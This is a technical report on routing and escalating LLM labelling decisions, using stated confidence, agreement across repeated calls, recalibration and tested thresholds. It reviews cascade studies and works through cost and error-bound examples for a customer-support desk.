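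Cacioli's preregistered plan failed. To avoid training on wrong answers, it kept only the 1,107 questions on which the most common answer was right. Nearly all of those had high confidence targets, so the model learned to state high confidence everywhere, and AUROC fell to 0.509.

Cacioli then put the other 893 questions back, which was not part of the registered plan. This time AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.774, higher than the 0.701 for the entropy of the model's first-token probabilities. A control model trained on shuffled confidence targets stayed at 0.501, so the gain came from the match between questions and targets.

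The trained model almost always gave its confidence as 5% or 95%. Answers marked 5% were right 22.3% of the time, and those marked 95% were right 77.1%. At the desk's prices, both groups would go to review, so the better ranking would save nothing. The training also lowered accuracy on trivia from 57.2% to 49.7%. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from other subjects, AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616, a much smaller gain than on the kind of question the model was trained on.

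## Escalating when cheap calls disagree

A threshold turns an agreement score into a routing rule. The desk sends each message to a cheap model three times. If all three calls return the same label, the software acts on it. Otherwise, it sends the message to a stronger model or a person. With more calls, the desk can accept less than full agreement, such as four matching labels out of five.

### What the cheap calls cost

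Suppose a cheap call costs 1 unit and a strong call costs 20. Each message gets three cheap calls, and a share d of messages escalates to the strong model because those calls disagree, so the average cost per message is 3 + 20d. Sending every message directly to the strong model costs 20 per message, so the scheme saves money only if d is below 0.85. If 30% of messages escalate, the average cost is 9. If all of them do, it is 23, which is 3 more than using the strong model alone.

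With k cheap calls and a strong call that costs γ times as much as a cheap one, the condition for saving money becomes d < 1 − k/γ, where d is the share of questions escalated. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, derive the same condition and show that it is hard to meet when k is large. With ten cheap calls and 30% of questions escalated, a strong call has to cost more than 14.3 times as much as a cheap one. They conclude that ten calls can never save money when the ratio is about 12, but their formula allows a saving at that ratio if fewer than about 17% of questions escalate.

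Running the cheap calls in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't lower the cost. If a cheap call takes one second and a strong one takes four, the average wait is 1 + 4d seconds, or 2.2 seconds with 30% escalated. Running the cheap calls one after another raises the average to 4.2 seconds, slightly longer than using the strong model for everything. Escalated messages always take longer than if they had gone straight to the strong model.

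One advantage of sequential calls is that the software can stop as soon as two labels differ. If the model is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, the first two calls disagree on 35% of messages, so the average number of calls per message falls from 3 to 2.65.

The length of a model's reasoning can greatly change the price gap between strong and cheap calls, because suppliers charge by the token and usually include the reasoning written before the answer. Suppose the strong model's tokens cost 20 times as much, but it uses 300 of them where the cheap model uses 1,500. A strong call then costs only 4 times as much as a cheap one, and making three cheap calls first saves money only if fewer than 25% of messages escalate. If the strong model reasons at greater length, the gap widens. The desk should calculate the ratio from its own bills, not from a price list.

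### Cascades built on agreement

#### Repeated answers from one model

*Large Language Model Cascades with Mixture of Thought Representations for Cost-efficient Reasoning* (Yue, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that sends each question to GPT-3.5-turbo first and to GPT-4 only if the cheaper model's answers are inconsistent. GPT-4's output tokens cost 30 times as much. The researchers sampled about 20 answers from GPT-3.5-turbo for each question and accepted the most common one if its share reached a threshold. They tested the system on six sets of mathematical, symbolic and causal reasoning questions.

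The best versions drew some samples with a prompt to reason in words and the rest with a prompt to write a short program that computes the answer. Their average accuracy was about 92.9% at 40% of the cost of GPT-4 alone, which averaged 93.1%. When both prompts were for reasoning in words but had different worked examples, accuracy was 92.4% at 57% of the cost.

In the cases the researchers present, a model that reasoned wrongly in words often made the same mistake after reading different worked examples, but made a different mistake when it wrote a program. This suggests that a new prompt can expose a repeated error if it makes the model work in a different way.

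The saving depends partly on the baseline. GPT-4 answered each question it received three times, both on its own and in the cascade. A system that calls its strong model only once per question would save less, because the cheap answers would make up a larger share of the total cost.

The cheap model also has to be good enough for the task. With Llama 2 13B in place of GPT-3.5-turbo, the cascade still worked on date questions. On the grade-school maths and causal questions, the small model's answers seldom agreed, and the results were poor. Showing GPT-4 the two conflicting answers as hints helped slightly on the date questions but greatly reduced accuracy on the other two sets. An escalated message should therefore probably go to the strong model without the cheap calls' labels.

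#### One answer each from several models

In *Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference*, Kolawole, Dennis and colleagues (2024) asked several models once each instead of asking one model many times. Each stage of their cascade is a group of models of similar size. If a large enough share of the group gives the same answer, the cascade stops. Otherwise the question goes to a group of larger models. The method needs no training, and about 100 labelled examples were generally enough to set a stable threshold for agreement.

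The test used commercial prices from September 2024. The three first-stage models, with 8 or 9 billion parameters each, together cost $0.58 per million tokens. The three second-stage models together cost $2.58, and the final model, Llama 3.1 405B, cost $5.00. A question that goes through all three stages therefore costs about 63% more than one sent straight to the largest model. If half the questions reached the second stage and a fifth reached the third, the average would be $2.87 per million tokens.

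The paper reports prices 2 to 25 times lower than those of other cascades at similar accuracy, on tasks that included maths problems and news headlines. One of those other cascades calls a model eight times to check each answer. The comparison doesn't show how much a customer would save over using the largest model.

For classifiers on rented hardware, Kolawole and colleagues compared the cascade with the best single model. However, they calculated cost by multiplying each stage's hourly price by the share of items that stopped there, so an item that moves on isn't charged for the earlier stages. Charging for every stage an item passes through makes the savings much smaller.

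| Task | Items that stopped at the first stage | Saving as reported | Saving with every stage charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 73% | 68% | 52% |
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 93% | 35% | 30% |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 52% | 43% | 12% |
| Choosing how a sentence continues (SWAG) | 71% | 26% | 9% |
| Sentiment of financial tweets | 65% | 24% | 3% |

The price gap between the models explains most of the pattern. The larger model's hardware cost five times as much per hour as the smaller models' for the small photographs, but only 1.6 times as much for the financial tweets, so a cascade could save little on the tweets.

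#### Open-ended answers

*Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith, 2025) extended the method to translations and summaries. Several small models each write one answer, and the cascade scores every answer by its average similarity to the others. If the highest score is below a threshold, Llama 3.1 70B answers instead. Otherwise, the cascade returns the answer with that score.

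The researchers tried several measures of similarity, from word overlap to models trained to compare meaning. A desk would have to choose its measure carefully, because "the customer wants a refund" and "the customer doesn't want a refund" share most of their words.

The table shows the best cascade's quality when it used 40% of the large model's computation, and the time the cascade took to nearly match the large model's quality. Each task has its own quality scale.

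| | Quality, cascade | Quality, 70B model | Time, cascade | Time, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a given passage | 0.843 | 0.827 | 163 ms | 410 ms |
| News summaries | 0.261 | 0.267 | 4,041 ms | 6,632 ms |
| French to English translation | 0.747 | 0.747 | 516 ms | 1,319 ms |
| Trivia without a source text | 0.750 | 0.807 | 315 ms | 368 ms |

The times assume that the small models run in parallel on separate hardware. The cascade did well except on trivia, where a threshold on a single small model's token probabilities gave better quality (0.776) for the same computation. Answering trivia depends on facts that the small models may not have learned, while the other three tasks supply the text to work from. Labelling customer messages is more like those three, though the prompt would need to include the shop's returns policy if a label depends on it.

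#### Tests from 2026

In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), two cheap models answer first, and if they disagree, a panel of four models decides. This method matched the full panel's accuracy on every benchmark. On competition maths problems from 2024, it got 70.0% right, compared with 36.7% for repeated sampling with the same average number of calls. The comparison doesn't account for the price of each call, and it doesn't separate the effect of the routing rule from the benefit of consulting different models.

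Pishehvar and colleagues tested small open models on grade-school maths and found that the semantic entropy of the small model's repeated answers separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.871. Escalating questions by entropy produced accuracy up to nine points higher than escalating the same number at random.

On invented arithmetic problems, where entropy had looked just as promising, a rule that only counted the digits and operations in each question did equally well without calling a model. A desk can likewise check whether long messages account for most of its disagreements. If they do, it may be able to escalate by length and skip the extra calls.

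### When a single better model costs less

Agreement cascades are hard to justify when the price gap between the two models is small. *Conformal Cascade* (2026), which proposes a cascade with guaranteed accuracy, assumes that a call to the larger model costs 2.7 times as much as one to the smaller. At that ratio, three calls to the smaller model cost more than one call to the larger. The cascade can still save money in the paper's experiments because they draw 16 answers from each model, but a desk that needs only one answer from the larger model is better off calling it directly.

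When errors are expensive, which errors go uncaught matters more than the price of the calls. Suppose the support desk pays $0.02 for a cheap call and $0.40 for a strong one, and the strong model is right on 95% of every kind of message. The desk acts on the strong model's label without further review. The table applies these figures to the two cases from the previous section, in which the cheap model is right 80% of the time.

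| Per 1,000 messages | Strong model only | Three cheap calls, independent errors | Three cheap calls, same wrong label repeated on 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages sent to the strong model | 1,000 | 487 | 141 |
| Cost of calls | $400 | $255 | $117 |
| Wrong labels acted on | 50 | 25 | 157 |
| Total cost, at $40 per error | $2,400 | $1,255 | $6,397 |

The cascade that spends the least on calls has by far the highest total cost. When cheap calls agree on a wrong label, the message isn't escalated and the error gets through, so a low escalation rate doesn't show that the cascade is working. The cascade can save at most $340 per 1,000 messages on calls, and nine additional errors would cancel that saving.

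The desk could also make one cheap call and escalate when the stated confidence is low. Two more calls per message add $40 per 1,000 messages, the price of a single error, so they save money if they catch two more errors per 1,000 messages without adding escalations. Where errors cost almost nothing, the extra calls save money only if they reduce the share of messages escalated by more than 10 percentage points. They may not do either. In Meyer and colleagues' trivia test, stated confidence ranked answers much better than the agreement of three further calls did.

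### Escalating to a person

A human review costs the desk $4, and three cheap calls cost $0.06. The price of the calls therefore hardly matters when disagreements go to a person, and the scheme's value depends on how well disagreement identifies wrong labels.

In *CoAnnotating*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of dividing labelling work between GPT-3.5-turbo and people, one based on disagreement among the model's answers and the other on its stated confidence. They used six sets of texts, with tasks such as sorting news by topic, recognising paraphrases and predicting whether a conversation would turn hostile. They gave the model each text in seven different prompts, including a plain instruction, a true-or-false question, a multiple-choice question and a question that suggested an answer.

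The researchers measured uncertainty either by the entropy of the seven labels or by the average confidence the model stated with them. They had the model label the texts it was most certain about and people label the rest. They then trained a small classifier on the combined labels and measured its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms. The averages below are calculated from the published scores on the six sets.

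| Share labelled by the model | Random division | Stated confidence | Entropy, one prompt repeated | Entropy, seven prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 71.3 | 73.7 | 70.2 | 73.9 |
| 40% | 67.9 | 70.5 | 67.9 | 71.9 |
| 60% | 65.0 | 68.8 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| 80% | 62.5 | 63.1 | 63.4 | 66.8 |

With human labels only, the average was 75.5. Entropy over the seven prompts was the best guide at every level, but it was only slightly better than stated confidence until the model labelled most of the texts. Repeating one prompt was little better than dividing the texts at random, because the model usually gave the same label every time. This supports varying the prompt on a desk whose labels hardly change across repeated calls.

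Stated confidence did worst on the news topics, where the model gave 94.3% of the texts a confidence between 0.8 and 1, and on the paraphrases, where higher confidence went with poorer agreement with the human labels. GPT-3.5-turbo is an old model, and newer ones often give more informative confidence scores, so the ranking of the two signals may not hold today.

The results depended more on the task than on the signal. Li and colleagues estimate that the model could label about a third of the news topics with no loss of quality. For predicting hostile conversations and detecting opinions on abortion, giving the model any share of the labels lowered the score.

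A later study, *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (Pangakis and Wolken, 2024), shows how many errors remain when every call agrees. The researchers had GPT-4 redo 27 yes-or-no labelling tasks from published social science research. The 11 datasets came from password-protected archives or directly from the people who collected them, so the model was less likely to have seen the answers in training. GPT-4 labelled each text at least five times at a temperature of 0.7, and about 85% of the labels were the same every time.

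The consistent labels had 19.4% higher accuracy than the others, which could mean percent or percentage points. GPT-4's accuracy averaged 86% over the 27 tasks. If the repeated labels had the same average accuracy, the consistent ones were right about 88% or 89% of the time and the inconsistent ones between 70% and 74%.

Consistency was therefore informative, but so many labels were consistent that they would still contain roughly 70% of all the errors. On the support desk, a model with these figures would cost $5,600 per 1,000 messages with no review, $4,400 to $4,600 with review of only the inconsistent labels, and $4,000 with review of every label. Reviewing everything costs least because the consistent labels fall just short of the 90% accuracy needed to make skipping review worthwhile at the desk's prices.

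The average over 27 tasks also hides large differences between them. On nine tasks, GPT-4 either missed more than half of the texts that belonged in the category or put more wrong texts than right ones into it. Pangakis and Wolken recommend checking the model against human labels on every new task, and the same advice applies to its consistency.

### Disagreement that a stronger model can't settle

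Pangakis and Wolken note that inconsistent labels can come from poor performance, real ambiguity or randomness, and that a consistency score doesn't show which. In Li and colleagues' study, the texts on which GPT-3.5-turbo's labels varied most include examples of poor performance and of ambiguity. In one, the model wrongly labeled two reports about a storm as paraphrases, although they gave different times and described the storm differently. A stronger model could probably get this right.

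Another was a news item about a phone company's plan to launch a video-streaming phone. Annotators labeled it science and technology, and the model chose business. Both labels are reasonable, so a stronger model could only guess which one the annotators preferred. If the desk's definitions of "refund" and "cancellation" overlap in the same way, rewriting them will help more than escalating.

Missing knowledge causes a similar problem. On PopQA's questions about obscure facts, Pishehvar and colleagues found that both the small and the large model lacked the knowledge to answer, so escalation was the wrong response. They describe three levels of difficulty. Both models answer the easy questions correctly and both fail on the hardest, so escalation helps only with those in between. Sending the questions with the most disagreement to the strong model may therefore spend the most money on questions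 it can't answer either.

Jitkrittum and colleagues identified this weakness in confidence thresholds, which ignore the strong model's chance of success. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (Warren and Dras, 2025) estimates that chance without calling the strong model. In its cascade from Llama 2 13B to Llama 2 70B, a model with 86 million parameters predicts from the question how likely the 70B model is to be right. A separate classifier combines this prediction with signals from inside the 13B model to estimate whether escalation would turn a wrong answer into a right one.

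They compared this with a threshold on the 13B model's highest token probability, set to escalate 40% of questions. On five sets of multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, the new method reached the same accuracy while escalating 15% to 34% of questions, which cut total computation by 10.1% to 42.5%. The largest saving came on the yes-or-no questions, but the prediction about the large model can't explain it, because the signals from inside the small model worked slightly better there without that prediction.

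A desk that uses models through an API can't see those internal signals, but it can still build the part that reads only the message. To build it, the desk needs a sample of messages that each have both the strong model's label and a checked label.

A simpler test is to take a few hundred messages on which the cheap calls disagreed and have the strong model and two reviewers label each one independently. Where the reviewers agree with each other and the strong model matches them, escalating to the model is worthwhile. Where the reviewers agree but the model gives a different label, such messages should go straight to a person. Where the reviewers disagree, the message is probably unclear. For example, if a customer writes only "I don't want this any more", the strong model may answer "refund" every time, but it has no more information than the cheap model had, so the software should ask the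 customer what they want.

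## Setting thresholds from labelled outcomes and combining the signals

The desk's prices give it a threshold of 0.90, but it needs messages that a reviewer has also labelled to find out which scores correspond to 90% accuracy.

### Recalibrating a score

Recalibration replaces each raw score with an estimate of how often answers with that score are correct. The desk fits this mapping on checked messages and applies it to new ones. The method works for stated confidence, token probabilities and agreement scores.

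Binning groups the messages by score and uses each group's accuracy. Logistic scaling, also called Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bs)),

where s is the raw score and the checked messages determine a and b. Isotonic regression allows any shape as long as the estimate never falls when the score rises. Where the sample breaks this rule, the method merges neighbouring scores until the rule holds.

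On desk B, which has only two confidence values, all three methods give the same corrected numbers as before, 0.95 and 0.575. The methods differ when there are more values. Suppose the model splits its 400 less confident messages between 0.95 and 0.93, and is right slightly more often at 0.93.

| Stated confidence | Messages | Right | Binning | Logistic | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 600 | 570 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
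| 0.95 | 200 | 110 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.575 |
| 0.93 | 200 | 120 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.575 |

Binning keeps the reversal, although chance often produces a five-point difference between two groups of 200. Isotonic regression merges the two groups and uses their joint accuracy, 230/400. The logistic curve has to be smooth across the groups, so it overestimates the middle group's accuracy by 15 points. With the threshold at 0.90, all three methods automate the same 600 messages, for the same $2,800 a day.

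A desk can choose a single threshold without recalibrating. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, a 2026 study of automated exam scoring, collected a small and a large model's scores for 2,100 decisions, simulated every threshold from 0.01 to 0.99, and kept the cheapest threshold that nearly matched the large model. This method uses only the order of the confidence values, and it can fail when they are bunched too closely. Recalibrated values are more useful when some errors cost more than others, because the desk can then compare the same value with a threshold of 0.99 for a $400 refund and 0.2 for a canned reply.

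As on desk A, recalibration can't help a score that doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran and colleagues had four models rate their own answers to factual questions, using ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain", then fitted an isotonic regression on 1,000 other questions with known answers.

| | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.241 | 0.018 | 0.533 |
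| GPT-4o | 0.266 | 0.001 | 0.546 |
| DeepSeek | 0.159 | 0.032 | 0.559 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.187 | 0.005 | 0.604 |

Recalibration almost eliminated the calibration error, but the AUROC stayed between 0.53 and 0.60, because isotonic regression never reverses the order of two scores. (The paper's text gives the error after recalibration as 0.005 to 0.032, which leaves out the table's figure for GPT-4o.) GPT-4o was right on 63.7% of the questions and had an AUROC of 0.546. With those values, at most about 8% of its answers could form a group that is 90% right, so a desk using these scores would still review nearly everything.

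Simple corrections need few labels. Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, examined a commercial model that returns a probability for each option. The model was right on 79.5% of the messages, with an average confidence of 88.1%. Islam corrected it by temperature scaling, which converts each probability to log-odds and divides the result by one fitted number, the temperature. A temperature of 2, for example, turns 0.99 into 0.91. Fitting the temperature on 50 labels cut the median ECE on other messages from 0.092 to 0.059, and fitting it on 400 labels cut it to 0.058. A single temperature can't correct errors that differ along the confidence scale. It also can't raise the probability of the right option on the 6.2% of messages where the model gave that option exactly 0.

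### How many checked messages a threshold needs

Suppose the desk tolerates an error rate of up to 10%. It has checked messages on which three cheap calls agreed, and found 3 errors among 150 returns messages and 2 among 40 technical messages. The observed error rates, 2% and 5%, are both below 10%, but the technical sample is so small that the true rate for technical messages could be above 10%.

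The 95% upper bound shows how bad the true rate could plausibly be. For k errors in n messages, it is the error rate R at which k errors or fewer would turn up only 5% of the time:

Σ C(n, i) × Rⁱ × (1 − R)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to k.

With k = 0, this gives the rule of three. The bound is about 5% for the returns messages, so the desk can automate them, but about 15% for the technical messages, so it can't automate those yet. If errors continue at about the same rate, the desk needs to check about 60 more technical messages, since 5 errors in 103 would bring the bound just under 10%.

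The number of labels a category needs depends mostly on how far its true error rate is from the limit. To have roughly an 80% chance of passing, a category with a true error rate of 2% needs about 60 checked messages. At 5% it needs about 180, and at 8% about 1,300. Labelling 1,300 messages would cost $5,200, so the desk may do better to keep reviewing such a category or look for a signal that splits it.

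A bound on the average error rate can also allow a poor threshold. Desk B's 600 most confident messages have an error rate of 5%. The desk could also accept 92 less confident messages without review, and although 42.5% of these are wrong, the average would stay just under 10%. But each of these messages adds $17 in expected error costs and saves only $4 in review, so the daily cost rises from $2,800 to about $4,000, about the same as reviewing everything. The desk should check the error rate in each band of scores separately, or set a stricter limit for the average.

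### Thresholds for each category and what breaks them

If the desk pooled the returns and technical messages, it would have 5 errors in 190 and an upper bound of about 5.5% on the error rate. Both categories would pass, although most of the evidence comes from the returns. If the true error rate on technical messages is 15%, errors cost an expected $6 for each one the software handles, compared with $4 for a review.

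The same model can also need opposite corrections on different tasks. The model Islam tested was overconfident on banking messages, but Islam cites an audit by Rafe and Das that found it underconfident on police reports of road crashes. *RouteNLP* (2026), a routing system for language tasks, accordingly sets a separate threshold for each combination of task and model, using 500 labelled examples for each.

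A new model version invalidates the old thresholds because they were based on the previous model's errors. The desk can still use the reviewers' labels to choose new thresholds by running the new model on the same messages and counting its errors.

A change in traffic is harder to notice. Suppose the model is wrong on 2% of clothing returns and 20% of electronics returns. When electronics make up a tenth of returns, the overall error rate is 3.8%. If a sale raises their share to 60%, the overall error rate rises to 12.8%, even though the model and its scores are the same.

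Labelling only escalated messages causes a different problem. If desk B reviews only its 400 less confident messages, the model appears to be right 57.5% of the time. The desk has no labels for the 600 messages the software handled, so the error rate there could rise from 5% to 20% without appearing in any report.

Random checks fix this if the desk weights them correctly. Suppose it checks a random tenth of the 600 automated messages and finds 3 errors. Each checked message represents ten, so the desk estimates 30 errors in the 600. Adding the 170 errors among the reviewed messages gives 200 in 1,000, or 20%. Without weights, the desk would count 173 errors in 460 checked messages and put the model's error rate at 38%.

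### Trust or Escalate

The bound above applies to one threshold chosen in advance. A desk that tries many thresholds on the same messages and keeps the best one will sometimes pick one that did well by chance. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) solves this problem for language models that act as judges, predicting which of two answers to a question, or two summaries of a text, most people would prefer.

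#### Simulated annotators

To measure confidence, the researchers simulate several human annotators. In each prompt, they show the judge up to five examples of one annotator's past choices and ask how that person would choose. With five such prompts, the confidence is the average probability the judge gives to the most favoured choice. Where each example has only one human label, they vary the examples from prompt to prompt.

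| GPT-4-turbo judging chat replies | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.215 | 0.550 |
| Token probability, one prompt | 0.217 | 0.642 |
| Five prompts, random labels on the examples | 0.113 | 0.705 |
| Five prompts, real annotators' labels | 0.095 | 0.723 |

Most of the improvement remained when the examples had random labels. It therefore seems to come more from averaging over different prompts than from imitating particular people, which is encouraging for a desk that has no record of who labelled what. The formula uses token probabilities, so a desk without them would have to count the labels instead, which gives a coarser score.

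#### Testing the thresholds

The method tests thresholds in order, starting with the strictest. At each one, it counts the errors among the checked items that pass and calculates an upper bound on the error rate. It stops when the bound exceeds the tolerated rate and keeps the previous threshold.

Suppose that on the support desk 150 checked messages score at least 0.95, with 3 errors and a 95% upper confidence bound of 5% on the error rate. Lowering the threshold to 0.90 gives 220 messages, 9 errors and a bound of 7%. At 0.85 there are 300 messages and 24 errors. The observed error rate is 8%, but the bound is 11%, which is too high, so the desk keeps 0.90.

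Because the desk tests thresholds in a fixed order, it doesn't need to correct for the number of thresholds. The procedure can choose a threshold that is too loose only if the strictest such threshold passes its test, and the bound limits the chance of that. The desk does have to start at a threshold that about 30 messages reach, because with fewer messages even a perfect record won't pass.

For a cascade, the researchers calibrate the cheapest judge first, then the next judge only on the items the first one left undecided. The error rate of the whole cascade is a weighted average of the judges' error rates, so it can't exceed the highest one. To keep the total chance of failure at 10% with three judges, the researchers allot a third of it to each judge. Items that no judge is confident about remain undecided.

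#### Results and assumptions

The cascade ran from Mistral 7B through GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4-turbo. The researchers used 500 labelled examples for calibration and repeated the experiment with 1,000 random splits of the data.

| | Summaries, target 90%: items judged | Summaries: runs that met the target | Chat replies, target 85%: items judged | Chat replies: runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
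| GPT-4-turbo on everything | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, confidence taken literally | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4-turbo, observed error below the limit | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Cascade with tested thresholds | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Choosing the threshold by the observed error rate failed about half the time, because an observed rate close to the limit is about as likely to be below the true rate as above it. Testing a bound on the error rate instead brought the success rate to the guaranteed 90% and hardly changed the share of items judged. On chat replies, GPT-4-turbo made only 17.5% of the cascade's judgements.

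Whether the cascade saves money depends on the baseline. With five simulated annotators, it cost 43% less than calling GPT-4-turbo five times, but 2.8 times as much as calling it once. With one prompt per judge, it cost 34.5% less than a single GPT-4-turbo call and still judged 60.9% of the items.

The cascade also tended to leave items undecided when people disagreed about them. Human annotators agreed with the majority 81.5% of the time on the undecided items, compared with 90.2% on the items the cascade judged. On the desk, the undecided items would be the ambiguous messages.

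The guarantee requires the calibration examples and the future items to come independently from the same source. It covers only the average over all accepted items, so results in one category could be much worse. It also allows for failure in one calibration sample in ten. Jung and colleagues tested a change in the data, milder than a new product line would bring, by calibrating on replies from some chatbots and judging replies from others. The target was met in more than 90% of runs, but the share of items judged at the 85% target fell to 55.4%.

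### HyPAC and later guarantees

*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides labelling between a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a person. Two thresholds split a single uncertainty score into three ranges, one for each labeller. On a calibration sample, the method estimates an upper bound on the error rate for every pair of thresholds. Among the pairs whose bound is within the error limit, it picks the one that makes labelling cheapest. It can use randomly selected labels, weighted as in desk B's audit.

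HyPAC limits the error rate over all items, including those labelled by people, which it counts as correct. Trust or Escalate limits the error rate over accepted items only. The same percentage is therefore a different limit in each method. If half the items go to people, a 5% limit over all items allows the models to be wrong on 10% of the rest.

With a limit of 5% and two small Qwen models, HyPAC saved 78.5% of the cost of human labelling on a set of maths problems. Using the fast model and a person saved 70.9%, using the reasoning model and a person saved 67.2%, and Jung and colleagues' method saved 43.4%. On general-knowledge questions, adding the reasoning model raised savings only from 49.0% to 49.4%. These percentages depend on the researchers' assumption that human work costs the same as 32,768 generated tokens.

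Zeng and colleagues used token probabilities in their main experiments. When they replaced these with stated confidence averaged over ten calls, the results were less stable. On programming tasks, HyPAC's saving fell from 86.5% to 70.6%, while Jung and colleagues' method saved 87.5% with the same stated confidence.

The guarantee is weaker than it looks. The proof assumes that the reasoning model is at least as accurate as the fast one at every level of uncertainty, which would be false for a specialist like the one that failed on warranty disputes. The search also starts with the most permissive thresholds, so each pair that is too loose could pass by luck, and the argument for a 5% failure rate doesn't account for these repeated chances. The default bound also relies on a normal approximation, which gives an upper bound of 0 for any sample without errors, however small. The paper offers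 other bounds that hold for small samples, and a desk should use one of those.

Other recent methods use conformal prediction, which turns a score into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. *Conformal Cascade* accepts the small model's answer when the set contains exactly one answer, and otherwise calls the larger model. In most comparisons on 18 multiple-choice benchmarks, it beat the best tuned cascade that had no such guarantee, with the largest gains on reasoning tasks.

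*Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) divides a total error budget among the stages. A desk with a 5% budget might allow the cheap model 3% and the strong model 2%, and could then see which model is using up its share.

*RouteNLP* also claims a guarantee, but its rule seems to bound the wrong quantity. It sets the threshold so that about 95% of the correct answers pass. With an uninformative score, about 95% of the wrong answers would pass too. The paper more sensibly recommends treating such thresholds as a starting point and monitoring the system in use, because the guarantees don't hold if the data changes.

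### Combining stated confidence with agreement

Few experiments combine stated confidence with agreement across repeated calls, and their results are inconclusive. Averaging the two signals made no reliable difference in Meyer and colleagues' test. SteerConf multiplies them but also varies its prompts, so its results don't isolate the effect of combining them. There is still reason to expect a benefit, because stated confidence was lower on most of the errors that DeepSeek Flash repeated in every call, which agreement alone would miss.

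A plain average discards information. A message with full agreement and a stated confidence of 0.60 gets 0.80, and so does one with agreement of 0.67 and a stated confidence of 0.93, although their accuracy may differ. With enough checked messages, the desk can measure accuracy directly for each combination of agreement and confidence. Suppose it makes three calls for each of desk B's messages and finds the following.

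| | Stated 0.99 | Stated 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| All three calls agree | 520 messages, 14 wrong | 240 messages, 60 wrong |
| Calls disagree | 80 messages, 16 wrong | 160 messages, 110 wrong |

Automating every unanimous message would cost $3,960 a day, including $40 for the two extra calls per message. Automating every message marked 0.99 would cost $2,800, without the extra calls. Automating only the messages that meet both conditions would cost $2,520. This combined rule lets through 16 fewer errors than stated confidence alone and 60 fewer than agreement alone.

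These figures are invented, and on a real desk one signal may add nothing. The desk can check by comparing the costs of using one signal and using both, on messages it didn't use to choose the rules. With finer scores, it can fit a logistic regression with both signals as inputs, which is logistic scaling with one more coefficient to estimate.

### Comparing the methods

The label counts below assume a 10% error limit, except for safety detectors.

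| | Extra cost | Checked messages needed | What it detects | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction on reporting confidence | None, or a longer reply | About 500 to compare two prompts | Doubts that the model finds on a second look | Lowers all the numbers alike |
| Cost or threshold in the prompt | None, or more reasoning | A new test for each wording | Answers the model is willing to withhold | The model applies a threshold of its own |
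| Category rule | A detector, and $4 per flag | 300 known cases to test a safety detector | Messages where errors are costly or common | The detector misses the message |
| Stated confidence, threshold in code | None | About 60 to 180 per category | Messages the model finds hard | Bunched numbers, confident errors |
| Agreement of three cheap calls | Two more calls | About 60 to 180 per category | Answers that vary | The model repeats the same error |
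| Recalibration | None | 50 for a temperature, several hundred or more for isotonic regression | Nothing new, but makes scores comparable with prices | The model or traffic changes |
| Tested threshold with a guarantee | None | About 400 to 500 | Thresholds that only looked good by luck | New messages differ from the sample |
| Random audits | $4 per message checked | None in advance | Confident and repeated errors, changes over time | Too few checks to find rare errors |

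### A layered pipeline for the desk

The methods work best in an order that lets each one catch what the others miss:

1. A category detector reads every message. Safety matters go to a person whatever the scores, because no realistic test could show that the software handles them well enough. So do categories in which the model is wrong too often.
2. Three cheap calls label each remaining message, preferably with at least one reworded prompt. If they agree and the category has passed its test, the software acts. Otherwise the message joins the review queue, or goes to a stronger model first where checks have shown that this helps.
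3. Stated confidence orders the queue, with the lowest first. Once the desk has enough labels, it can also require a minimum confidence before the software acts.
4. Reviewers check a random sample of the messages the software handled, without seeing the scores.

With both conditions in force, desk B has 480 messages to review, and the model is wrong on 186 of them. Suppose the reviewers finish only 400 by the end of the day and the software has to act on the other 80. If the reviewers start with the messages the model was least confident about, 16 errors go through, compared with about 31 if they review in random order.

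Agreement comes before stated confidence here because the desk can use it from the start without trusting any number the model writes. If stated confidence works better on the desk's own messages, the desk should put it first and drop any extra calls that don't help enough to justify their cost.

An inexpensive daily audit can show when the error rate has risen. Checking 25 of desk B's 520 automated messages each day costs $100 a day and gives 175 checks a week. These checks would find ten or more errors in about 0.3% of weeks if the error rate is 2%, and in about 98% of weeks if it has risen to 10%. The desk can therefore stop automating and retest the thresholds when a week's checks find ten or more errors. It should also count errors by category, since a small category can fail badly without adding many errors to the total.
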